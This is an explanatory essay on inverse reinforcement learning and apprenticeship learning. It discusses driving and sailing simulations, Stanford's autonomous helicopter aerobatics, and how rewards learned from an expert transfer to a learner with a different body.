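Neu and Szepesvári tested the sailing problem on a lake of four by four waypoints, counting the states in which the learned policy chose a different leg from the best one. The natural gradient again clearly performed best, averaged over five runs. They report that preliminary tests on larger lakes went reasonably well.

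Both comparisons score the learner on whether it takes the expert's actions. This favours the gradient method, which directly minimises that difference, while the 2004 algorithm guarantees only a similar total reward, which a policy can earn with different actions. In the grid, however, the researchers helped the 2004 algorithm by scoring the best policy from its first 100 rounds, which a real user couldn't have identified. The true reward was available, so a fairer comparison would also have reported how much of it each learner earned.

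### The same car and the same boat

The sailing expert was the best policy for the learner's boat, so the expert and the learner had the same actions and dynamics, as they did in the motorway study. Neither experiment therefore tests what happens when the learner's body differs from the expert's.

The sailing reward would also transfer poorly to a different boat, because its six weights are the times that the expert's boat needs for each kind of leg and for changing tack. A heavier boat might need 10 units of time to change tack instead of 3. A learner sailing that boat but trained on the recovered weights would change tack as readily as the expert and arrive later than necessary. The goal of arriving quickly applies to any boat, but the recovered weights combine that goal with the performance of the expert's boat. The motorway features, such as being in the right lane, describe the car's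 position, so they would mean the same thing for a van.

### When the scale of a feature matters

Neu and Szepesvári developed their method because they saw that the 2004 guarantee tacitly assumes the designer already knows the right scale for every feature. In a simplified version of their example with two features, the expert's totals are (0, 1) and the learner's are (−0.1, 1), so they are only 0.1 apart. With equal weights, the learner earns 90 per cent of the expert's score. But if the true weights are (100, 1), the expert scores 1 and the learner scores −10 + 1 = −9.

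The guarantee still holds here because it limits the absolute difference between the scores, and only for weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Dividing the weights (100, 1) by 101 gives the expert a score of 0.010 and the learner −0.089, a gap of 0.099, within the guaranteed 0.1. The ratio of the scores isn't a reliable measure either. Adding 1 to every policy's total for the first feature wouldn't change any decision, but it would turn the scores of 1 and −9 into 101 and 91.

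An error of 0.1 may be harmless in one feature but disastrous in another. In the motorway experiment, the learned nice driver was in collision 0.01 per cent of the time, which amounts to a tenth of a second in contact with another car roughly every 17 minutes. That would be intolerable on a real road, yet the algorithm gives it about 400 times less weight than the difference in how long the expert and the learner spent in the left lane. A designer could scale the features so that collisions count for more, but would then have to decide by hand how much collisions matter, which inverse reinforcement learning was meant to avoid.

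### Learned rewards on new roads

A recovered reward should at least work on a road the expert never drove. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) filmed learned policies on a new stretch of simulated motorway. The "lawful" expert drives fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drives fast except near police cars.

A weighted sum of simple features can't express either rule. Suppose one feature is 1 when the car is going fast and another is 1 when a police car is near. Going fast then changes the sum by the weight on speed, whether or not the police are near, so the best policy either always speeds or never does. Levine and colleagues therefore built new features by combining simple ones, such as "fast and near police".

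With the simple features, the 2004 algorithm did only slightly better than a random baseline. It mispredicted 38.6 per cent of the lawful expert's actions, compared with 42.7 per cent for the baseline, and drove at an average speed of 1.05, while the expert averaged 2.41. The method with combined features mispredicted 22.9 per cent of the actions and drove at an average speed of 2.31. The task suits the new method because the task has many irrelevant features and a reward that the older algorithm cannot represent.

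One variant in the same comparison extends maximum margin planning by using decision trees to add features. Its average speed was 2.41, the same as the lawful expert's, and it mispredicted only slightly more actions than the method with combined features. In the video, however, it sometimes speeds in the right lane, the only behavior the lawful expert avoids.

*Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, a follow-up paper by Levine, Popović and Koltun, tests transfer to new roads more directly. On a similar motorway, the expert drove as fast as possible, but no faster than twice the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of a police vehicle. They predicted the reward from the features using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar predictions for similar inputs, which also learned which features matter. They recovered a reward on one randomly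 generated road, then trained policies for that road and four others. Because they knew the true reward, they could measure how much of it each policy lost.

On the original road, with features in discrete steps, the Gaussian process was only modestly better than maximum entropy and the earlier method with combined features, but it was much better on the new roads. The older methods had found rewards that worked on the original road but depended on the wrong features, a problem that testing on that road alone would largely have hidden. The results were similar when people supplied the demonstrations, even though they drove imperfectly. Levine and colleagues note that they chose tasks that are hard to handle with weighted sums of features, and that maximum entropy should do about as well when good features are already known.

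The new roads had different traffic, but the car and its controls stayed the same. These experiments show that a recovered reward can carry over to new surroundings. A learner with a different body would also need the reward to carry over, but the experiments didn't include such a learner.

Later simulations made the driving problem larger and the rewards more flexible. *Learning to Drive using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Deep Q-Networks* (2016) combined the 2004 projection method with a neural network that estimates Q, to handle more states than an exact solver could. In *Advanced planning for autonomous vehicles using reinforcement learning*, You, Lu and colleagues (2019) used a neural network for the reward itself. They let the reward depend on the action as well as the state, arguing that a state-only reward can't capture a driver's preference for certain actions. Including actions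 can tie a reward to a particular body, but their actions are general ones, such as "accelerate" and "left-turn". A separate controller carries them out, so a van could use the same list.

### Driving research in 2025 and 2026

Surveys still feature inverse reinforcement learning prominently. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists it and behavioural cloning as the two main types of imitation learning for driving. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) calls the 2004 motorway results promising and identifies reward ambiguity as the method's main problem.

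Many current planners also separate scoring from the search for behaviour. They generate candidate paths for the next few seconds, score each one and return the best. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) treats the scoring network as a learned reward and searches for paths that score higher than any of the original candidates. The search samples paths around the planner's proposals, keeps the best and samples again around those. It improved the results of seven existing planners without retraining them.

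Such work often sets the reward without inferring what drivers want. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, replays recorded traffic and grades a planned path with a published formula. *FlowR2A* (2026) builds its reward from that formula, and *FactorDrive* (2026) adds the formula's score to a measure of how close the path is to the recorded one. *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets its reward weights by hand, using the formula as a guide. It gives imitation of the human driver a weight of 0.1 and the other terms 0.5 or 1.0, to put safety ahead of style. This is the hand-tuning that Abbeel and Ng wanted to replace, although engineers now have a benchmark to tune against. Having a public grading formula also reduces the need to infer a reward from drivers.

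Inferred rewards are more useful when the aim is to reproduce human behaviour. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) recommends them for simulating the other drivers a self-driving car will meet, whose trade-offs are hard to write down. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* also describes a 2025 system that applies apprenticeship learning when the user takes over from the computer, and uses what it learns to refine the car's safety constraints.

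*TreeIRL* (2025) plans city driving by combining inverse reinforcement learning with tree search, which explores branching sequences of future actions. Its simulated tests cover staying in lane and keeping a suitable speed and distance behind other cars, in more than 7,000 scenarios from about 40 hours of driving in Las Vegas. One measure is how far the planner's path strays from the human driver's. The human drivers were operating the self-driving car manually, so here too the expert and the learner had the same vehicle.

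## How did a computer learn helicopter aerobatics from a human pilot?

Researchers at Stanford University used apprenticeship learning outside simulation to teach a computer to fly aerobatics with a real model helicopter. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary on the work, describes an earlier project that trained a program to copy a pilot's actions in a small plane. Like other behavioural clones, its policies failed in states that were missing from the training data. The commentary says this was because the policies had no information about how the vehicle worked or what the pilot was trying to do. The Stanford team tried to learn both from a human pilot's helicopter flights.

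### The same helicopter, but different sensing

The main aircraft was an XCell Tempest, a competition model 135 centimetres long that weighs about five kilograms. The pilot stands on the ground and flies it by radio with four inputs. Two tilt the helicopter forwards, backwards and sideways, and a third turns its nose. The fourth, called the collective, sets the angle of the rotor blades, which changes the thrust. A negative collective reverses the thrust, which lets the helicopter hold its height upside down.

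The computer was also on the ground. It sent its commands through the pilot's own transmitter, using a port meant for training human pilots. The signals were essentially the same as if someone had moved the sticks, so the expert and the learner had the same actions and the same dynamics.

The pilot watched the helicopter from the ground, while the computer combined readings from an onboard orientation sensor with positions from GPS or, during aerobatics, from cameras on the ground. The cameras located the helicopter five times a second, to within about 25 centimetres. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) note that their pilot judged the helicopter's distance from the ground better, while the computer measured rotor speed more accurately.

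The computer and the pilot also differed in timing. The computer updated its commands ten times a second in the first experiments and twenty times a second in later ones. The papers give no reaction time for the pilot, so the difference can't be calculated from them. In simulation, noise in the computer's estimate of the helicopter's state and the lag from filtering vibration out of the sensor readings affected its flying most.

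### Learning how the helicopter responds

No textbook model accurately predicts how a helicopter will behave from its dimensions and specifications, so the team had to learn the dynamics from flights. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006) predict the helicopter's accelerations along its own axes. Once gravity is subtracted, the forces on the helicopter don't depend on where it is or which way up it is, so one simple equation per axis covers every orientation. Along the axis of the rotor shaft, the acceleration is

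a = A·v + g + C·u + E·s² + D + noise.

Here v is the speed along that axis, g is the part of gravity that acts along it, u is the collective input and s is the helicopter's total speed. A represents drag, C the effect of the collective, E the extra lift a helicopter gains in fast flight, and D any remaining constant push. Linear regression finds the values of A, C, D and E that best fit the recorded flights.

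For flips and rolls, the team built its model from five minutes of data in which the pilot moved each control back and forth at various speeds. All of the data came from upright flight, because the sensors were less accurate upside down. The model was still good enough for the computer to fly the helicopter through repeated flips.

If a controller worked in simulation but not in the air, the team added the data from the failed flight to the model and tried again. They never needed more than three rounds. Standard exploration algorithms would crash a real helicopter by deliberately visiting states that the model predicts badly.

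### A reward with 24 features

The 2006 reward is a weighted sum of 24 squared quantities, all of which count against the learner. They cover:

- errors in position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation, compared with a target flight
- the size of each control input
- the change in each input since the previous time step
- errors added up over time, which help to correct a steady disturbance such as wind.

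The researchers wrote the target flights by hand. The target for a flip, for instance, is to rotate 360 degrees in place. The weights determine the trade-offs, such as how much extra control movement is worth making to stay a metre closer to the target.

To find the weights, Abbeel and colleagues recorded a pilot's flight and ran the 2004 algorithm on it. They report that the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that each round's weights reflect only what the earlier policies still lacked, so a policy trained on them can fail to control something as basic as height, which would wreck the helicopter in a single flight.

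The researchers therefore chose the weights by hand. They compared the computer's flying with the pilot's, found the features that differed most, and raised or lowered the weights on those. They say this follows the philosophy of inverse reinforcement learning but not its strict formulation.

For the flip, the researchers spent about an hour choosing weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in the simulator. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it didn't do when the pilot flew it, so they increased the penalty on changes in the inputs. They reused the flip's weights for the roll. The paper doesn't separately describe the weights for the tail-in and nose-in funnels, the other two manoeuvres, in which the helicopter flies sideways in a circle with its tail or nose pointing at the centre.

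The papers don't report any manoeuvre flown with weights taken directly from the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The 2006 paper's conclusion says that apprenticeship learning algorithms determined the reward, but this is true only in a loose sense. The researchers adjusted the weights themselves, using the pilot's flight to decide which way to change them.

### Turning the reward into control inputs

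Once the computer has a model and a reward, it has to find a policy. If the dynamics are linear and the penalties are quadratic, a method called the linear quadratic regulator (LQR) finds the best policy exactly and efficiently. This policy multiplies the current errors by a table of fixed numbers to get the control inputs.

An invented example with one error and one input shows how the weights affect the result. Suppose the helicopter is e metres from its target height, an input of u changes this error by u metres, and each step adds a penalty of e² + r·u². If r = 1, the best policy removes 62 per cent of the remaining error at every step. If r = 10, control inputs are penalised more heavily and the best policy removes only 27 per cent. If the helicopter is too twitchy at r = 1, a designer can raise r and solve the problem again.

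A helicopter's dynamics aren't linear, so the team repeatedly approximated them with linear ones around the flight that the current policy would produce, then solved the LQR problem to get a better policy. This failed at first for flips and rolls because the handwritten targets were too far from anything the helicopter could do. The team then started with a fictitious helicopter that follows the target almost automatically, and gradually changed its dynamics to match the real one's over successive rounds.

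The penalty on changing inputs also caused trouble, because a flip needs some sudden changes. The team first planned the inputs for a flip, assuming no disturbances. They then penalized the controller that flew the helicopter only for changes that weren't in the plan.

Later versions recalculated the controls twenty times a second during the flight, looking two seconds ahead. In a strong wind, one gust pushed the helicopter so far off course that it had to turn inward by 90 degrees to get back. The computer could calculate this turn from the reward and the model, even though a recording of the pilot's stick movements would not contain it.

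### One intended flight behind several imperfect ones

Writing the target flights by hand became the main limitation. In a tic-toc, for example, the helicopter swings quickly back and forth with its tail towards the ground, like an upside-down pendulum. Its angle, thrust and movement depend on each other in complicated ways, and the targets the team wrote for this manoeuvre failed repeatedly.

In *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008) get the target from the pilot instead. Even an expert never flies a manoeuvre perfectly, but the errors differ from one attempt to the next, so combining several attempts can reveal what the pilot was trying to do.

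Averaging the pilot's flights moment by moment doesn't work, because the pilot flies at a slightly different pace each time. Suppose the helicopter makes a brief four-metre hop two seconds into one flight and four seconds into another. The average flight has two hops of two metres, a path the pilot never intended and the helicopter may be physically unable to follow.

Coates and colleagues assume that there is one hidden flight, the intended one, and that every demonstration is a distorted copy of it:

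yⱼ = z(τⱼ) + δⱼ + noise

Here yⱼ is the j-th snapshot in a recording, including the control inputs, and z is the intended flight. The snapshot corresponds to moment τⱼ of the intended flight, and δⱼ is a slow drift in position, included because pilots find it hard to keep the helicopter over one spot. Between snapshots, τ advances one, two or three steps, depending on how quickly the pilot is flying that part. The intended flight must also roughly follow the dynamics model.

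Only the recordings are known, so the algorithm alternates between estimating the flight and estimating the timing:

1. Start by spreading each recording evenly along the intended flight.
2. Keep the timing fixed and estimate the intended flight from all the recordings and the dynamics model together.
3. Update the estimates of how noisy the recordings and the model are.
4. Keep the intended flight fixed and find the timing that best matches each recording to it. This uses dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition.
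5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

The researchers also gave the algorithm the kind of advice a novice pilot gets. They told it that the helicopter should stay in place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and in one vertical plane during loops. Part of the "intended" flight came from this advice rather than from the demonstrations. The advice is useful because combining the recordings can't remove an error that the pilot makes every time.

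Lining up the recordings also improved the dynamics model. The basic model leaves out the air that the helicopter sets in motion, and during some manoeuvres its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by up to three times the acceleration of gravity. These errors were similar each time the helicopter reached the same point in a manoeuvre, so the team could fit a separate model for each moment of the flight, giving the most weight to data from within a second or two of it.

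The reward then penalises departures from the inferred flight, its control inputs and the changes in those inputs. The exact weights mattered less than before. Abbeel and colleagues found in 2010 that a fairly wide range of rewards worked well, probably because the helicopter could fly the inferred target almost exactly. When a target is impossible to fly, the weights determine which errors to accept.

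### Did the computer outfly the pilot?

With the new method, the computer flew the tic-toc successfully on its first attempt. It also flew two complete airshows, each a rapid sequence of manoeuvres including rolls, flips and stall-turns. For each new manoeuvre or airshow, the pilot gave about ten demonstrations, and the team used the best five or so. The team reported that teaching the helicopter a new manoeuvre took less than an hour.

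| Flight | Source of the target | Source of the weights | Computer's position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail-in funnel, 2006 | Researchers | Researchers, guided by the pilot's flight | 1.5 m over twelve circuits |
| Rolls in place, 2006 | Researchers | Same weights as the flip | 4.6 m |
| Rolls in place, 2008 | Pilot's demonstrations and advice | Researchers | 2.3 m |
| First airshow, 2008 | Pilot's demonstrations and advice | Researchers | 3.29 m, later 1.75 m |

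The figures for the funnel and the airshow are root mean square errors, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. The figures for the rolls are standard deviations, which measure how much the helicopter's position varied. The airshow improved after the team added data from the computer's own flights to the dynamics model.

Most of these numbers compare the computer with an earlier version of itself. The clearest comparison with people is for the funnel. Abbeel and colleagues write that expert pilots can maintain the same accuracy for at most one or two circuits, but they give no measurements of human funnels. For the tic-toc, Coates and colleagues plot the computer's flight over the pilot's and conclude that the computer did significantly better. Garett Oku, the pilot in the later experiments, agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations.

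According to the abstract of the 2008 paper, the computer outperformed the pilot in all cases, but according to the introduction, it flew as well as the pilot and often better. The second claim is easier to defend. The plots and the pilot's own opinion support it, but the papers have no table that scores the computer and the pilot on the same measure. They mostly measure error against a target path that the computer was programmed to follow and that a pilot isn't trying to reproduce exactly.

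The computer could do better than its demonstrations because combining several flights and the advice removed many of the pilot's errors from the target, and the computer then followed the target more consistently than a person can.

The computer also flew a manoeuvre without a demonstration of it. In "chaos", often considered the hardest aerobatic manoeuvre, the helicopter flips in place while spinning rapidly about its vertical axis. Oku demonstrated only ordinary flips. The team then removed the direction of the nose from both the reward and the main model, so that the controller controlled the rotor regardless of where the nose pointed. They produced chaos by adding a spin of 320 degrees per second. An advantage of having a reward is that the goal can be changed in this way, although here people made the change rather than the computer.

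### Landing with the engine off

Emergency landings are the best evidence in these papers that a difference between expert and learner can matter even when both fly the same aircraft. If the engine fails, a pilot can land by autorotation. The pilot lets the helicopter descend so that air flowing through the rotor keeps it turning, pitches back near the ground to slow down, and then uses the energy left in the rotor to land gently.

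For the descent, Abbeel and colleagues based the target on typical values from the pilot's flights: 8 metres per second forwards, 5 metres per second downwards and a rotor speed of 1,150 revolutions per minute. The slowing-down phase, which begins nine metres above the ground, needs a full target flight, and the obvious choice was one of the pilot's own landings.

The safest landing for the computer was different from the safest one for the pilot. The pilot preferred to arrive fast, because he could judge the distance to the ground well and pitch back at the right moment to turn forward speed into rotor speed. The computer estimated that distance less well, but it could hold the rotor speed more accurately on the way down, so it needed less forward speed. The team therefore took the pilot's best landing and slowed it down. The computer landed this way 25 times without damaging the helicopter.

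The researchers could make this change because they knew what the pilot was trying to achieve, which the recorded path doesn't show. A planner given a reward for touching down slowly, level and with enough rotor speed might have found the slower landing without their help, if it accounted for the computer's sensing errors.

### Which reward would suit another aircraft?

A path-tracking reward penalises the helicopter for any departure from where it should be at each moment. A trade-off reward instead specifies goals, such as staying in place, keeping height and using the controls smoothly, and leaves the learner to find the path. Abbeel and Ng objected in 2004 that path tracking works only if the task is to follow the path. Aerobatics is largely a task of this kind, which helps to explain why path tracking worked so well here.

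The 2006 reward combines the two types, since its weights express trade-offs but most of its features measure distance from a handwritten path. The 2008 method moves most of the information into the path. Its researchers contrasted it in 2008 with inverse reinforcement learning, which extracts a reward "rather than a trajectory", but in 2010 they presented it under the heading of learning a reward function.

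Either type is more useful on a new aircraft than a copied policy. In the one-dimensional example with r = 1, the best policy applies an input of 0.62 for each metre of error. Suppose a nimbler helicopter moves four metres instead of one for each unit of input. Under the old policy, an error of 1 metre becomes an error of about 1.5 metres on the other side, then 2.2 metres, and keeps growing until the helicopter crashes. If the computer keeps the reward and solves the problem again with the new dynamics, it applies an input of 0.24 and leaves an error of about 6 centimetres.

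The inferred path is harder to reuse. The 2008 algorithm adjusts it to fit the dynamics of one particular helicopter, including the errors in its model. A weaker helicopter may not have the thrust to follow the path, and the reward would then favour the flight that stays closest to it, even if a wider, slower loop would be better. The penalty for departing from the pilot's control inputs transfers worst, because the same stick position produces a different thrust in another aircraft.

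A trade-off reward based on position, height and speed would be a better choice, since these mean the same thing for any helicopter. Even this reward wouldn't transfer perfectly if it penalized control inputs, as the 2006 reward does. In the example, r sets the penalty for one unit of input, and that unit has four times the effect on the nimbler helicopter. The Stanford work doesn't show how well such a reward transfers, because the team never recovered one that didn't depend on a target path.

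The team also flew the Synergy N9, but it was very similar to the Tempest, with the same blade length and nearly the same weight. The papers don't report using either aircraft to fly a path learned on the other. Abbeel and colleagues write that their system coped with modest changes to an aircraft by updating the dynamics model from new flights, without rebuilding the controllers. They compare this to the short time a human pilot needs to get used to a modified helicopter.

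In *Parameterized maneuver learning for autonomous helicopter flight*, Tang, Singh and colleagues (2010) used several demonstrations to learn adjustable versions of a manoeuvre, so the computer could generate many related target paths instead of repeating one. This helps when the manoeuvre has to change, but the paths must still suit the helicopter's dynamics.

Human pilots can adapt to a much wider range of helicopters than the Stanford method can. *Live Science's Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly* quotes Ng saying that Oku "can pick up any helicopter, even ones he's never seen" and fly amazing aerobatics. The Stanford method would probably need Oku to fly a very different helicopter first, so that it could learn a new dynamics model and a new path.

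## How can a learner with a different body use the expert's reward?

Garett Oku and the Stanford computer flew the same helicopter, so one model of its dynamics was enough. When the learner has a different body, the program needs a model of the expert's dynamics to fit the reward and a model of the learner's dynamics to train the learner on that reward.

### Crossing a flower bed

In an invented example, a courier delivers parcels to a house behind a flower bed. The courier can cross the bed in 2 minutes or walk round it in 6. Crossing damages the flowers, which the courier considers as bad as c extra minutes, so crossing counts as 2 + c minutes and going round counts as 6. A robot that will take over the job records the courier crossing.

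If the courier is acting sensibly, 2 + c is less than 6, so c is below 4. The robot is slow on soft earth and needs 5 minutes to cross and 6 to go round, so it should cross only if c is below 1. A courier with c = 0.5 and a courier with c = 3 would both have crossed, but the robot should cross in the first case and go round in the second. More recordings of the same courier at the same flower bed wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

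An algorithm will still produce an answer, but the answer depends on how it handles the unknown c. If c can't be negative, maximum entropy picks c = 0, since that makes the observed crossing most probable, and the robot crosses. Another program might treat every value from 0 to 4 as equally likely, which gives an average of 2. Crossing is then expected to lower the reward by 7, so the robot goes round. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a robot that will learn nothing more about the reward does best by acting on the average reward. But that average depends on the probabilities the program starts with.

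A second courier, who cares equally about the flowers but walks more slowly across them, can settle it. This courier needs 4.5 minutes to cross and 6 to go round, and goes round. So 4.5 + c is more than 6, and c is above 1.5. The robot still doesn't know c exactly, but every value between 1.5 and 4 gives the same advice, which is to go round. The second courier is informative because the choice was closer for that body. (Researchers have since proved theorems about what several experts with different dynamics can reveal.)

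The example also shows why fitting the reward requires knowing the expert's dynamics. Suppose the program had only the first courier's recording and used the robot's crossing time of 5 minutes for the courier. It would infer that c is below 1 and send the robot across. If c is really 3, each crossing costs 8, while avoiding it would cost 6.

Matching the expert's feature totals leads to the same mistake. The first courier's totals are 2 minutes and one crossing. The robot can take either 5 minutes with one crossing, a distance of 3 from the courier's totals, or 6 minutes with no crossing, a distance of about 4.1. A robot that matches the totals as closely as possible therefore crosses, again at a cost of 8. The 2004 guarantee doesn't apply here, because it requires that the learner be able to get close to the expert's totals.

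### Demonstrating with the learner in mind

The first courier could also settle the question alone by going round on purpose. With c = 3, the courier loses one minute by doing this. A robot that assumes the courier chose the best route for itself concludes that c is above 4 and goes round too, which saves 2 minutes on every later delivery.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse this kind of teaching with an example about office supplies. A person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, and the robot doesn't know θ. The person can make two items. The robot can make 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

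Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. The robot then concludes that θ is somewhere below one half and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. She gives up 0.02 during the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards.

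In the best joint arrangement, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, whereas an expert maximising her own immediate reward would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. So the standard assumption that experts demonstrate their own best behaviour discards information that a learner with different abilities could use.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated grid with 500 randomly chosen rewards. The ordinary expert went straight to the area with the highest reward and stayed there, while the teacher also visited other good areas. Robots trained on the teacher's demonstrations lost significantly less reward. In this experiment the demonstrator steered the robot, so demonstrator and learner had the same body. Teaching across bodies would also require the person to know roughly what the robot can do.

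### What the transfer requires

The robot could use the courier's c because both could measure the time taken and tell whether they had walked on flowers. A reward transfers between bodies only if both can measure its features and those features mean the same thing for both.

The expert and the learner can use different calculations for the same feature. In *Skeletal Feature Compensation for Imitation Learning with Embodiment Mismatch*, Hudson, Warnell and colleagues trained simulated humanoid robots on a recording of a person walking. The person's skeleton and the robots' had different joints, so no single formula could find the relative position of the right hand in both. They wrote one function for the person and another for the robot, both producing the same quantity.

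The learner also needs a way to find out what its own actions do. In the garden, someone has to discover that the robot takes 5 minutes to cross. This number can come from a model of the robot or from trials, but trials on a real robot take time and can damage the robot and the flowers.

Finally, the two bodies must have overlapping abilities. Howard, Braun and Vijayakumar (2013), in *Transferring Human Impedance Behaviour to Heterogeneous Variable Impedance Actuators*, put no limit in principle on how different the bodies may be, but they assume that both can achieve similar success at the task. This assumption can fail even between two humanoid robots. In simulations for *HumiMimic* (2026), which transfers human-to-human interactions to humanoids, the Unitree R1 Edu could hug a person, but the HighTorque Minihi couldn't because of its broad shoulders and short arms.

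### From a human wrist to two robot joints

Howard and colleagues tested the transfer on a problem where the human body and the robot work very differently. People can stiffen a joint by tensing opposing muscles together, and relax it when they need it to give way. Some robot joints can change their stiffness using motors and springs. A soft joint is safer around people, and its springs can store energy for a throw.

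The study used two such joints. In the Edinburgh SEA, two motors pull on the moving part through two springs, much like a pair of opposing muscles. In the MACCEPA, one motor sets the angle where the joint comes to rest and a second motor tightens a spring. Howard and colleagues describe three ways to pass a person's behaviour on to either joint:

- Copy the commands. Sensors on the skin measure how active each muscle is, and the robot feeds these signals to its motors.
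- Track features of the movement. The robot works out the stiffness and resting angle of the person's joint at each moment and reproduces them with its own motors.
- Transfer the objective. The program infers what the person was trying to achieve and plans a new movement for the robot.

Copying commands requires a robot built much like a person, so it suits the Edinburgh joint but has no obvious meaning for the MACCEPA. Tracking features works on both, but it can preserve habits that make sense only for a human body. For example, the noise in human muscles grows with the strength of the signal that drives them, and people counter it by stiffening their joints when they need precision, such as at the end of a reach. Most robots have much less noise, and it doesn't grow in this way, so copying the stiffness wastes energy and makes them less compliant, with little gain in accuracy.

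As a simplified example, suppose a joint with stiffness k has an error of n/k, where n is the amount of noise, and requires k units of effort. The total of error and effort, n/k + k, is lowest when k is the square root of n. A person with n = 4 should therefore choose a stiffness of 2, while a robot with n = 0.25 should choose 0.5, which gives it a total of 1. Copying the person's stiffness would more than double the robot's total, to 2.125.

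Transferring the objective avoids this, but only if the model of the person includes the noise. If the program assumes the person is as steady as the robot, it will infer from a stiffness of 2 that errors matter 16 times as much as effort. A robot trained on that reward will also use a stiffness of 2, as if it had copied the person.

Human damping causes a similar difficulty. Damping slows a movement and uses up energy, and in human joints it is coupled to stiffness. A person throwing a ball can't avoid some damping even though it shortens the throw. Howard and colleagues note that a robot that can control stiffness and damping separately should copy the stiffness and keep its damping low.

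### The hitting task

The first experiment was a simulation in which a model of the human wrist hit a target as hard as possible. The movement lasted 0.18 seconds, and the wrist minimised the cost

J = w₁(q − q*)² − w₂v + w₃∫τ² dt.

Here q is the joint's angle at the moment of impact, q* is the target angle of 30 degrees, v is the speed at impact and τ is the torque during the movement. The three terms stand for accuracy, speed and effort, and their weights were 0.9970, 0.0025 and 0.0005. The weights look lopsided because the terms have different units. With angles in radians, missing the target by 5 degrees carries the same penalty as hitting it about 3 radians per second more slowly.

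The program had to find the weights from the demonstrated movements, the wrist model and the three terms. It used a method that Syed and Schapire developed from game theory. In each round, the program planned the wrist's best movement under the current weights, compared each term with its value in the demonstration, and raised the weight on any term that the demonstrator kept lower than the plan did. It used the wrist's dynamics in every round. After the weights settled, it planned a movement for the robot, using the robot's dynamics, angle, speed and torque.

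The table shows the average cost for the two simulated robots from random starting positions. Lower is better, and only the speed term can make the cost negative. The wrist's cost was −0.026.

| What the robot received | Edinburgh SEA | MACCEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle commands | −0.014 | no counterpart |
| Stiffness and resting angle | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Objective | −0.027 | −0.066 |

All three methods reproduced the hit, so someone judging by eye might have accepted any of them, but they differed in how well the robot hit. With the objective, the Edinburgh joint hit as well as the wrist, and the MACCEPA did far better by moving in a very different way. Howard and colleagues attribute this to the MACCEPA's mechanism, which is apparently better suited to hitting than opposing muscles or opposing springs. Tracking the wrist's stiffness prevented the robot from using this advantage.

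This is a direct test of passing a reward to a different body, which the driving, sailing and helicopter experiments were not. It is also an easy test. The demonstrator was a computer model that actually minimised the cost, and the program was given the three terms to look for. The researchers gave the robots the same inertia, damping and friction as the wrist, and adjusted their springs and geometry to give similar ranges of torque and stiffness, so the bodies differed mainly in how their motors or muscles produced torque.

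### Real muscle recordings

Two further experiments used real people and robots, with a different method for each robot. For the MACCEPA, Howard and colleagues tested only feature tracking. A person with sensors on the forearm moved the wrist from side to side with relaxed muscles, held it still while tensing it three times, then moved it again with tense muscles. Over 25 seconds, the robot followed both the stiffness and the resting angle well, with a slight delay, which the researchers attributed to its slow motors. Such tracking may be enough for remote control, because the operator can see the robot and correct it.

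The researchers transferred an objective from human recordings to only one robot, the Edinburgh SEA. The person held a handle attached to a hinged paddle and tried to hit a hanging ball as hard as possible within 0.2 seconds. The researchers recorded three hits from each of five starting angles and averaged each set. They then fitted the wrist model to this person and inferred the weights for accuracy, speed and effort. The robot's motors were slower than the human wrist, so the robot had half a second to hit the ball.

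The person drew the wrist back and then swung it at the ball. The robot did the same when it used copied commands, but its movement was smaller and it was much slower at impact. When it used the inferred objective, it started earlier, moved its motors more and sent the ball farther.

The results agree with the simulation, although Howard and colleagues illustrate them with one example movement rather than averages. Nobody knows the person's true objective, so the researchers couldn't check the weights against it. They argue that the task still tested the weights, because too much weight on speed and too little on accuracy would have made the robot miss the ball or hit it too early, and in earlier work a poor model of the dynamics had led to bad weights. But a successful hit shows only that the weights were good enough for this task. The researchers also chose the three terms themselves, and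 they list this choice as an open problem for more complicated tasks.

### Walking like a person

Researchers have applied the same idea to human walking paths. They recorded people walking to given positions and finishing in given orientations. A program then looked for the criterion that these paths optimise, using one search inside another. The outer search sets weights for the criterion, the inner search computes the best path for those weights, and the outer search adjusts the weights until the computed paths match the recorded ones. The humanoid robot HRP-2 could then use the resulting model to choose natural-looking paths.

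A path across the floor is convenient to transfer because it leaves out the knees and ankles, where a person and a humanoid differ. Clever and Mombaur, in *An Inverse Optimal Control Approach for the Transfer of Human Walking Motions*, include more of the body. They describe walking by the movement of the centre of mass and the feet, the orientation of the upper body and the duration of each phase of the step. Instead of bending at the knee, the legs in their model lengthen and shorten with springs and dampers. With different parameters, the same model can represent a person or a humanoid, so a criterion recovered from one can also be defined for the other.

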